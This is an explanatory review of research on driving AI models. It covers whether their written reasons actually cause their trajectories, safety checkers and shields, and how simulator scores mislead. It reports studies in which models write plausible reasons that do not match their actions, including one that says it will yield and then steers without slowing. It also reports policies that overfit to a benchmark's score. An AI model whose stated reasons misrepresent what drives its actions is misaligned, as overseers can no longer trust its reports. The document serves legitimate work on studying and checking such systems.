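The model learned to write reasons from 700,000 labelled video segments. People checked or wrote roughly a tenth of the labels, and other AI models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. The labellers could pick causes only from the two seconds before a decision, so that they could not cite something that had not happened yet. They watched the next six seconds to see what the driver decided. The labels are therefore an observer's best guess about why the driver braked or turned. A model that imitates them perfectly will write reasons that sound right to an observer,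 whether or not those reasons produced its own trajectory.

Training a model to write reasons does seem to improve its driving. In difficult scenes, a version trained to write them produced trajectories about 12% closer to the human driver's than a version trained only on trajectories. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call this functional reasoning and distinguish it from faithful reasoning. Training on reasons could improve the network's internal features, for instance by making it more sensitive to pedestrians, even if the finished model doesn't plan from the sentence it writes.

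Alpamayo's design also allows its action expert to ignore the written reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert receives the stored internal values for the images, the car's recent motion and the instructions, as well as those for the written reason. It could therefore brake for a pedestrian directly from the images, through what research on concept models calls a side channel.

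### Rewarding agreement between words and driving

After imitation training, Alpamayo-R1's reasons often failed to match its trajectories. In one example, the written plan was to stop and then accelerate, but the car stopped halfway and never moved off. NVIDIA's researchers used reinforcement learning to correct this. The model produces several reasons and trajectories for the same scene, and training favours those with above-average rewards.

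One reward measures the quality of the reason, which a larger model grades from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference label. Another reward measures whether the text agrees with the trajectory. A program converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they don't or if the program cannot interpret the text. A further reward discourages unsafe trajectories.

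The table shows results for a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model. The trajectory error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Rewards | Grade for reasons | Agreement | Trajectory error (m) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| Quality of reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| Quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
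| Quality, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

When the team rewarded only the quality of the reasons, the reasons improved by nearly half but matched the driving less often. A developer who judged this model by its text would have thought it was becoming easier to understand. Adding the agreement reward corrected the mismatch and also made the trajectories more accurate.

But the agreement reward compares only what the car does. "Slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the red light" both match a trajectory that slows down, even if only one of them, or neither, caused it. *WorkDrive* (2026), which trains a model for roadworks, shows that a model can easily satisfy a check like this. Its reward compares the declared manoeuvre with the direction the trajectory curves, and agreement reached 100% after training. This is a useful guarantee that the label matches the trajectory,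 but the check doesn't cover the reasons for the manoeuvre.

*Counterfactual VLA* (2025) gives the text a more active role. The model lists its intended manoeuvres, reasons about what could go wrong, and writes a corrected list that guides the trajectory. The paper reports up to 17.6% better trajectory accuracy. An engineer can compare the two lists to see what changed, although the model still has the images and might have made the same correction without the text.

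### Checking every step of the reason

Foutter and colleagues wanted a stricter check than agreement on the manoeuvre. They first compared the Alpamayo model's outputs on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. Trajectories often improved even where an annotator judged the reasons to be the same or worse, so better driving was not a reliable sign of better reasons.

They then trained a planner to produce four things in order: a description of the scene, a justification, a named manoeuvre and a trajectory. In a perfectly faithful planner, each would depend only on the one before it. If someone overwrote "keep lane" with "turn right", the trajectory would have to turn right, because information from the cameras could reach it only through the named manoeuvre.

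Testing this during training is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the images, the justification follows from the description, the manoeuvre follows from the justification, and the trajectory fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. The planner receives reward for passing these checks and for accurate trajectories.

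The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training in the United States.

| Training | All five links consistent (%) | Trajectory fits the justification (%) | Trajectory error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7 | 43.2 | 6.12 |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 43.4 | 59.1 | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasons like an expert's | 57.5 | 64.8 | 4.28 |
| Accurate trajectories and Pinocchio | 61.4 | 71.1 | 4.32 |

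Pinocchio produced the most consistent planner, but nearly four in ten outputs still failed at least one check. Its trajectories were slightly less accurate than those of the best alternative. The comparison somewhat favours Pinocchio, because Google's Gemini model was used to label its training data and to evaluate the final results. However, Gemini's answers matched those of the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95% of the links in a sample of 100.

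The team also edited 66 scenes to add hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave an appropriate reason and a matching trajectory in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an updated version of Alpamayo-R1. That is about five scenes against three, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. The clearer result is that every model failed in more than 90% of the scenes. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

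Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that passing all the checks is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A planner could choose its trajectory directly from the images and then write an explanation consistent with it. Rewarding consistency might even train the planner to write more consistent explanations that play no part in its decisions. To rule this out, researchers have to change the written explanation and see whether the trajectory changes.

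### What happens when someone changes the words

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons that four models had written, then had each model plan again from the same images. Some edits removed the content by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler. Others changed the stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".

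A network may react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here *a*<sub>self</sub> is the trajectory from the model's own text, *a*<sub>T</sub> is the trajectory after the edit, *a*<sub>para</sub> is the trajectory after the paraphrase, and *D* is the average distance between two trajectories. For comparison, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked out the cameras.

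The table gives the average movement in metres. The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes from the rest.

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
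| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. This may be partly because ORION's planner receives an internal summary from the language model instead of the written words.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded much more consistently to the meaning of the words. Manalu and colleagues report that it has the same architecture as the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested, but that only Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning increased the words' influence on the model, though the comparison covers only two models.

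The effect is still modest. Rewriting the decision moved the trajectory 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, though that comparison is a little harsh because the cameras supply the whole scene and the sentence supplies only one decision. The end of the trajectory is a better measure, and it moved by an average of 2.1 metres. That could be a full response to a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right", but it would be far too little for a change from "stop" to "keep going". After six seconds, a car that brakes gently to a halt from 10 m/s is about 35 metres behind where it would have been if it had kept going.

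Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their trajectories. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. The test probably understates Alpamayo-1.5's consistency, because it checks only which side of its starting direction the car ends up on, so a car that nudges left in a right-hand bend counts as a mismatch. But bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and the typical end points for "left" and "right" differed by only one centimetre.

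AutoVLA's text therefore usually matches its driving, but the meaning of the text barely affects the driving. One likely explanation is that the driving instruction AutoVLA receives, such as to turn left, shapes both the text and the trajectory. An agreement score would rank AutoVLA well ahead of Alpamayo-1.5, but the edits suggest that Alpamayo-1.5 uses its text more. A developer who reports only agreement could easily conclude that the text influences the driving when it only describes it.

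Manalu and colleagues also erased an object that the model had named in its reason, such as a stopped lorry. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is evidence that the text depends on the images. But the new trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene Alpamayo-1.5's decision changed from nudging right to nudging left, while the trajectory stayed almost the same.

NVIDIA has since released a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, which it describes as a 34-billion-parameter model also trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* adds that the model can output named manoeuvres. The company says developers can ["inspect, validate and trust"] its reasoning. Results for the older models may not apply to the new one, but it is open, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat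 the edits on it.

Developers could make the action expert rely on the text by giving it no other input. But a sentence such as "stop for the pedestrian" does not contain the pedestrian's exact position or the shape of the road, so the car would drive badly. Concept layers have the same problem, because a description short enough to read leaves out details that the planner needs. It is more practical to let the planner use the images and reject any trajectory that does not match the written decision. Foutter and colleagues cite earlier work that does this while a robot is running. With such a check, the written decision would limit what the car can do, even if the reason beside it remained unproven.

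## Safety checks outside the policy

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a program that checks whether a vision-language-action model's trajectory matches the manoeuvre in its written output. But a trajectory that passes close to a cyclist would satisfy this check if the written output described the same manoeuvre. Another program could test the plan's safety directly and reject a dangerous plan regardless of the reason given for it.

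If that program is reliable, perhaps nobody needs to understand the policy. Developers could leave the policy as opaque as Roach and concentrate on a small checker that engineers can read in full and, ideally, prove correct. The safety case would then depend mainly on the checker rather than on a policy with 1.5 million parameters.

### Proposal, check and fallback

The idea of a separate safety check is older than self-driving cars. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a simpler second one based on the 747's. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the older design. The general arrangement, called Simplex, lets the complex controller operate only in states from which the simple one could still recover.

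In a self-driving car, the arrangement repeats these steps several times a second:

1. The policy proposes a trajectory, a manoeuvre or a control command.
2. The checker predicts where the car and other road users could go, and tests whether the proposal keeps the car safe.
3. If the proposal passes, the car carries it out.
4. If it fails, a fallback takes over, usually by braking.

In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the car accepts a new plan only if a safe fallback will still be available after the plan's next step. Otherwise, it follows the fallback it saved one step earlier. For example, a car approaching a parked van that could hide a pedestrian keeps driving only if it will still have room to stop after the next step. If it won't, it makes the stop it has already prepared. If the car starts in a safe state and its predictions cover everything other road users might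 do, it always has a safe trajectory to follow.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that brakes when no trajectory passes its check, and acknowledges that this braking lacks the assurance of an approved trajectory. For example, a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may avoid the lorry ahead but be hit from behind.

### A following distance with a proof

The best-known set of rules for a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at the company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They designed it to ensure that a car never causes a crash. They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it.

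For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case during that time, which is that the rear car accelerates at its maximum, *a*<sub>acc</sub>. The rear car then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

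Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.4 = 7.9 metres and reaches 16.5 m/s.
- It then needs 16.5²/8 ≈ 34.0 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 15²/16 ≈ 14.1 metres.

The safe gap is therefore 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 ≈ 28 metres, or just under two seconds of driving. The braking criterion De Cooman and Suykens used for their motorway options allows for no response time and assumes both vehicles brake equally hard, so at equal speeds it would require only its fixed safe distance.

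When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". The car may accelerate within the limit during the response time, but must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and if the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until it is safe again, at which point the same argument applies. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates the limit for each and obeys the strictest.

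When this checker rejects an action, the rule provides a faithful explanation: "The car braked because the gap was 25 metres and the rule required 28." But the rule doesn't explain why the policy chose to drive so close.

### Checking a trajectory or a single command

A safety checker can do more with a two-second trajectory than with a single control command. This is the strongest practical reason for a policy to have a readable output.

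Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s wants to move into the left lane, where another car is 15 metres behind and travelling at 20 m/s. With the same values as before, the safe gap between them is about 54 metres. A trajectory shows that the first car will be in the left lane in two seconds, when the gap will have shrunk to 5 metres, so the checker can reject the lane change before it begins.

A checker that receives a single steering command has to classify a tiny movement as safe or dangerous without information about the commands that follow. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to simulate the proposed command followed by the fallback, and to accept the command if the fallback can still bring the car to a known safe state. In the example, the first few commands would pass because the car could still return to the middle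 of its lane. The checker would intervene only when the car was close to the other lane, and by then the driver behind might already have braked.

If the safety checker and its assumptions are correct, the car is safe whether the policy outputs raw control commands or a trajectory, but a trajectory lets the checker intervene earlier and more gently. With raw commands, the checker could predict the path with a rollout, but it would then no longer be a small program that engineers could easily verify.

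The planned trajectory has to be long enough to be useful to a safety checker. PlanRL's trajectory covers one second, but a car travelling at 6 m/s needs 1.5 seconds to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the checker would have to add a stop to the end of each plan. It must also allow for how far the car strays from its planned path.

### Shields during training

A checker that replaces unsafe actions in reinforcement learning, during or after training, is often called a shield. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to join a motorway by choosing actions such as "left" or "accelerate". Before the simulated car acts, a model predictive controller calculates the path the action would produce, and a program compares it with the predicted motion of nearby vehicles. If the car would collide with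 one of them, the shield substitutes a safe action. The researchers report far fewer safety violations, including during training, with no loss of traffic efficiency. Fewer violations during training could matter on real roads, where a policy cannot learn by crashing.

A good reward does not prevent safety violations the way a shield does. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies trained with and without a shield in a simple grid world. The unshielded policy reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

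A shield can also be small enough to read. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that keeps a car on a simulated motorway at least 20 metres from others. In the simplest scenario, with two lanes and a fixed speed, rewriting the shield as a decision tree reduced its size from 358 to 7. However, a readable rule can still be poor. At the speeds used in these experiments, 20 to 29 m/s, RSS with the values above would require a gap of 43 to 79 metres behind a vehicle travelling equally fast.

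Some researchers use safety rules to shape the reward rather than to block actions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) added penalties based on RSS and reduced collisions at simulated junctions by an average of 21% compared with other rewards. It aimed to prevent a known failure in which a car drives into an obstacle because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for crashing. Shaping the reward this way makes the policy safer, but it doesn't block the dangerous actions the policy still chooses.

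### Reachable sets

RSS gives a formula for particular situations. Reachability analysis is more general and works out which states a car can get into, or be forced into, over the next few seconds. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, define the set of safe starting states as

$$S(t) = \{x_0 \mid \exists u\;\, \forall d\;\, \forall \tau \in [0,t]:\; \zeta(\tau; x_0, u, d) \in \Omega_{\text{safe}}\}$$

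A starting state *x*<sub>0</sub> is in the set if some sequence of controls *u* keeps the car safe at every time τ up to *t*, whatever disturbance *d* occurs. ζ is the car's state at time τ, and Ω<sub>safe</sub> contains the states in which nothing is wrong at that moment.

A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a lorry that blocks the road 15 metres ahead has not yet crashed, so its state is in Ω<sub>safe</sub>. But the car needs almost 19 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so the state is not in *S*. A checker given *S* can let the policy do anything while the state is inside the set and take over when it reaches the edge.

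*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested such a filter on an F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale racing car, in 30 runs of up to 25 seconds. Without the filter, the car crashed in every run, after an average of 36 metres. With it, the car never crashed and covered an average of 187 metres. However, every run started inside the verified safe set, and keeping to a track is much easier than dealing with traffic.

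The main difficulty is computation. The classical method divides every quantity that describes the car into a grid. With 100 values for each quantity, three quantities give a million combinations and six give a trillion. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a network to approximate the safe set, using data from a real vehicle driven at its limits. Their set covers loss of control as well as collisions, since a swerve that misses the obstacle can still make the car spin. But they use it as a cost during training, not to block actions. A checker is meant to be simple, but one that used a learned set would contain another neural network to verify.

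Reachability analysis can also check a named manoeuvre. In Lin, Illing and Althoff's *SanDRA* (2025), a language model ranks pairs of actions, such as "stop" and "stay in lane". A program expresses each pair and the traffic rules as logical formulas, then computes which states the car could reach while satisfying those formulas and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users. If no such state exists at some moment, it rejects the pair and tries the next. If every pair fails, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory. A reinforcement learning policy could supply the ranking instead.

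Computing this set exactly is usually infeasible, so SanDRA uses a slightly larger set that contains it. If the larger set is empty, the action is impossible to perform safely. If it is not empty, a safe path probably exists, but the system still needs its fail-safe in case none does. Lin and colleagues also stress that the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the system predicts the behavior of other road users.

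### Making the main system supply evidence

All these checks rely on a description of the scene, which usually comes from the same perception system as the policy's input. If perception misses a pedestrian, the policy may drive on and the checker will approve the action. Proving the checker correct does not prevent this, because the checker correctly evaluates the scene it is given, and the pedestrian is missing from that scene.

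Jackson and colleagues argue that giving the checker its own simple perception would not work, because it is hard to make a checker that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and catches a wide range of dangers. For example, lidar measures distance by reflecting light off objects, including snowflakes. A simple checker that braked whenever 10% of its readings were close could stop for snow, but one that waited for 90% could miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from motorcycles takes more complicated software, which is harder to verify.

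In their alternative, Certified Control, the main system must supply evidence that its action is safe. It sends the checker a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of lidar points. The lidar unit signs the points electronically, so the main system can leave some out but cannot invent any. The checker then makes three tests:

- Every point is beyond the car's stopping distance.
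- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead.
- No gap between neighbouring points is too large.

Each point shows that light travelled to it without hitting anything closer. If the points are at most 20 centimetres apart in each direction, an object wider and taller than that cannot be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked the light to at least one of them. The main system can use any method, including a neural network, to remove snowflakes. If it removes a fallen branch by mistake, the removal leaves a large gap and the checker rejects the certificate.

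Jackson and colleagues tested this approach on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The checker accepted certificates that the road was clear despite the confetti, and rejected certificates that left out the cables. It had 32 lines of code, which the team proved correct by hand. The main system's code for producing certificates had 2,162 lines, though all but 98 belonged to two general-purpose libraries.

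The evidence covers only obstacles of a certain size at one moment. A tall, thin pole could fit between the points, a paper bag looks the same as a rock, and a cyclist about to cross the lane is not yet in it. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) notes that it is uncertain whether the method suits tasks such as recognising signs. The car could also stop on an empty road if a fault kept the main system from producing a good certificate.

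Certified Control also works better with a readable output. To collect the right lidar points, the system has to know which stretch of road the car will use, and it can get this from a trajectory but not from a steering value.

### An emergency brake for Roach and PlanRL

Lim and colleagues added the same hand-written emergency-brake rule to Roach and PlanRL to test how a simple check affects a policy's driving. The table shows the results on their 76 CARLA routes.

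| | Roach | Roach with rule | PlanRL | PlanRL with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 59 | 68 | 67 | 70 |
| Average share of route completed (%) | 96 | 95 | 99 | 93 |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Red lights run per km | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Times stuck per km | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The rule raised Roach's success rate by 9 points and PlanRL's by only 3. PlanRL probably gained less because its car got stuck over six times as often with the rule, which cancelled much of the benefit. Lim and colleagues attribute the shorter distances to overly cautious braking. They also suggest that PlanRL could already brake well enough without the rule, but the collision figures don't support this, because the rule more than halved collisions for both policies from the same starting level.

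One remedy, used in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), is for the safety layer to send the planner verified information, such as an obstacle's location, instead of just overruling the planner. The planner can then find a path around the obstacle. A planner that outputs trajectories can use this information directly. The CARLA tests, however, involved a parked obstacle and no traffic.

### Wrong assumptions and hidden faults

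The proof for RSS holds only if other drivers behave as it assumes. If the front car in the earlier example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops almost 3 metres sooner, and a car following at exactly 28 metres could hit it. Assuming harder braking is safer, but the car must then keep a longer gap, up to 42 metres if the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

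Road conditions affect the safe following distance even more. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that a following distance suitable for an icy hill would make a car unusable on dry, flat roads. If the rear car could brake at only 1 m/s² and the other values stayed the same, the gap would be 130 metres. The checker therefore needs a good estimate of how slippery the road is, and that estimate can also be wrong.

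A good checker can also hide a bad policy, as the backup system hid the planner's fault in CW-Net's cyclist test. The F1Tenth car's controller crashed every time without the safety filter, but anyone who saw only the filtered runs would have seen a perfect record. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a shield could give "unjustified confidence in an unvalidated policy". Training with a shield may make this worse, because the policy has less need to learn to avoid danger itself.

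The policy's quality still matters because no checker catches every dangerous proposal. Suppose a checker misses one in 10,000. If the policy makes a dangerous proposal every hour, one gets through about every 10,000 hours; if it makes one every 1,000 hours, that becomes about every ten million hours. These estimates are optimistic when the policy and the checker share a perception system, because the checker is then most likely to fail when the policy does. Developers should therefore report how often the checker intervenes and how the policy drives in simulation without it.

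## What a score in simulated traffic shows

Most of the evidence on how well these policies drive comes from simulator scores. A score depends on the policy, how the other simulated road users behave, and what the scoring formula counts. Two teams can therefore test the same two policies and reach opposite conclusions, as happened with Roach and CaRL.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, a planner receives a recorded moment of driving and proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds. The test measures how far this trajectory is from the path the human driver took, then moves on to the next recorded moment, whatever the planner proposed. In a closed-loop test, the planner's output moves the simulated car, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up.

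Suppose a planner always drifts left by 10 centimetres a second. In an open-loop test with three-second plans, its error never exceeds 30 centimetres, because each plan starts from the human driver's position. In a 15-second closed-loop test, the car ends up 1.5 metres off course.

The two tests can rank planners in opposite orders. *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared several planners on nuPlan, with these results out of 100.

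| Planner | Information about the scene | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | centre line of the route | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | map and other road users | 76 | 44 |
| PDM-Closed | centre line and other road users | 44 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | centre line and other road users | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score, although it receives no information about other road users. It can probably still predict a human's path because drivers usually continue along their lane for the next few seconds. PDM-Hybrid adds learned adjustments to PDM-Closed that nearly double its open-loop score but leave its closed-loop score unchanged. The trajectory errors given earlier for models that write reasons, such as Alpamayo-R1, also measure distance from a human's path, so they are weak evidence of how well those models would drive.

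### How CARLA and nuPlan calculate their scores

CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed, *R*, by a penalty factor *p* for each infraction:

$$\text{driving score} = R \times \prod_j p_j$$

The factors depend on the type of infraction, and Jaeger and colleagues give the median as 0.65. A car that finishes its route with two infractions at that factor scores 100 × 0.65² ≈ 42. A car that gets stuck halfway with no infractions scores 50, so a car that fails to arrive can score higher than one that finishes.

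The score also falls steeply as routes get longer. Suppose a policy handles 84% of dangerous situations correctly and commits one median infraction, which multiplies the score by 0.65, in each of the others. Each situation multiplies its expected score by 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65 = 0.944. On a route with ten such situations, the policy averages 100 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 56. On a route with 90, it averages about 0.6, although it drives no worse. Jaeger and colleagues obtained the 0.6 figure by simulation and used it to question a published score of 56.8 for Think2Drive, another reinforcement learning policy. Its developers had reported the 84% success rate but had not explained which test routes they used.

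nuPlan's closed-loop score works differently. For each 15-second scene, the program calculates

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \prod_i m_i \times \frac{5P + 5T + 4S + 2C}{16}$$

The multipliers *m* measure whether the car causes no collision, stays on the road, drives in the right direction and makes at least some progress. *P* measures progress along the route, *T* whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, *S* obedience to the speed limit and *C* comfort. All range from 0 to 1.

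For example, a car that makes 80% of the expected progress, brakes uncomfortably and does everything else perfectly scores 100 × (4 + 5 + 4 + 0)/16 ≈ 81. If it also causes a collision with another car, its collision multiplier is 0 and so is its score. The benchmark then averages the scores over all scenes. An average of 90 could come from nine perfect scenes and one crash, or from ten scenes without a crash in which the car made only 68% of the expected progress (*P* = 0.68) but was otherwise perfect. Judging safety therefore requires looking at the collision component separately. In replayed traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 overall and 97.4 for avoiding collisions, which means that it caused a collision in about one of every 40 scenes.

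### Recorded human driving in simulated traffic

In replayed traffic, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, so if it brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it. In reactive traffic, the simulated road users respond to the tested car.

nuPlan's standard reactive traffic responds only in a limited way. Its vehicles follow the centre of their lane, and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets their acceleration. The usual form of this rule is

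$$a = a_{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *v*<sub>0</sub> is its desired speed, *s* is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and *s*\* is the desired gap, which grows with *v* and the closing speed. The formula has no term for vehicles alongside, so if the tested car starts to merge, an IDM vehicle in the next lane does not respond until the tested car counts as the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react in this mode, because nuPlan still replays their recordings.

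Recorded human driving scores 93.5 on nuPlan in replayed traffic but 80.3 in reactive traffic. The score for avoiding collisions drops from 98.8 to 85.6, and the score for time to collision drops from 94.3 to 79.8. The driving itself is identical in both tests, with the same progress, speed and comfort, so the whole difference comes from the simulated vehicles, which no longer do what the human was responding to.

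PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, scores 92.1 in the same reactive traffic, 12 points more than the human. This doesn't show that PDM-Closed drives better than people, because the human's recorded driving cannot respond to the IDM vehicles, as PDM-Closed can. PDM-Closed also builds candidate plans with the IDM rule and ranks them with a formula much like nuPlan's score, so the benchmark suits it unusually well.

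The scoring rules can be biased too. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that rules comparing the tested car with the human recording penalise planners that don't imitate people, however well they drive. Suppose the recorded driver passed a bus, but in the simulation another car has closed the gap. A planner that sensibly waits behind the bus will fall behind the recorded car and may lose points for it.

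### More realistic road users

Researchers have begun to replace the IDM vehicles with neural networks trained on recorded traffic. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) argue that IDM traffic can hide a planner's faults. They added one such network, SMART, to nuPlan and tested many planners with it. *Driving is a Game* (2025), which uses the same traffic, explains that SMART chooses each vehicle's next movement from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements, much as a language model chooses the next word. Hagedorn and colleagues found that scores in IDM traffic overestimate how well planners drive, some more than others, so some planners changed places in the ranking when tested with SMART.

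For *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, which gradually refines random noise into trajectories. Ten times a second, it updates the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, chosen by their distance, relative speed and direction. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The resulting distribution of times to collision is much closer to that of real traffic than the distribution with IDM. Peng and colleagues also show a vehicle controlled by the model adjusting its turn at a junction to avoid the tested car, whereas an IDM vehicle keeps to the centre of its lane and cuts across the tested car's path.

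With this traffic, the recorded human's score on one set of scenes rose from 75.9 to 94.3. On Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes, PDM-Closed had outscored Diffusion Planner, which learned from human driving, but it scored lower than Diffusion Planner in the new traffic. The table also includes the two planners' scores in replayed traffic, which come from a later paper on traditional planners by Look (2026).

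| Planner on Test14-hard | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 65.1 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

Peng and colleagues see the new ranking as evidence that their benchmark is fairer to learned planners. But both planners' scores in learned traffic are close to their scores in replayed traffic, where Diffusion Planner was already ahead. The learned vehicles may behave like the recorded people because they are realistic, or they may mostly repeat what the recorded vehicles did and hardly react to the tested car. The human's high score fits both explanations, since human driving also scores well when nothing reacts. To tell them apart, researchers could make the tested car do something the human didn't, such as stopping early, and compare the other vehicles' responses with how people respond when a real car does this.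 The choice of scenes matters too, because researchers originally chose the Test14-hard scenes for being difficult for PDM-Closed.

### Policies that overfit to their traffic

A reinforcement learning policy is both trained and tested with simulated road users, so it can learn habits that work only with them. CarPlanner trained only with traffic that never reacts, and its score fell when the other vehicles reacted. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, warn that reinforcement learning can overfit to its training environment.

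CaRL trained on a random mixture of half replayed and half IDM traffic. Its score barely falls, from 91.3 in replayed traffic to 90.6 in IDM traffic, while Diffusion Planner's falls from 89.6 to 82.7. This is good evidence that varied training traffic helps. However, CaRL trained on both kinds of traffic used in the test, so these scores don't show how it would cope with drivers who behave differently. The learned traffic in nuPlan-R would be a useful test, but Peng and colleagues did not include any policy trained by reinforcement learning.

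A policy can also overfit to the score. Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version of CaRL with a reward that copies the weights in nuPlan's formula, and doubled the training to a billion steps. This version scored 93.9 in replayed traffic, slightly above the recorded human driver. A planner can beat the human partly because people often drive a little over the speed limit and lose points for it. Jaeger and colleagues do not recommend this reward in general, because it made the policy worse in CARLA in early experiments.

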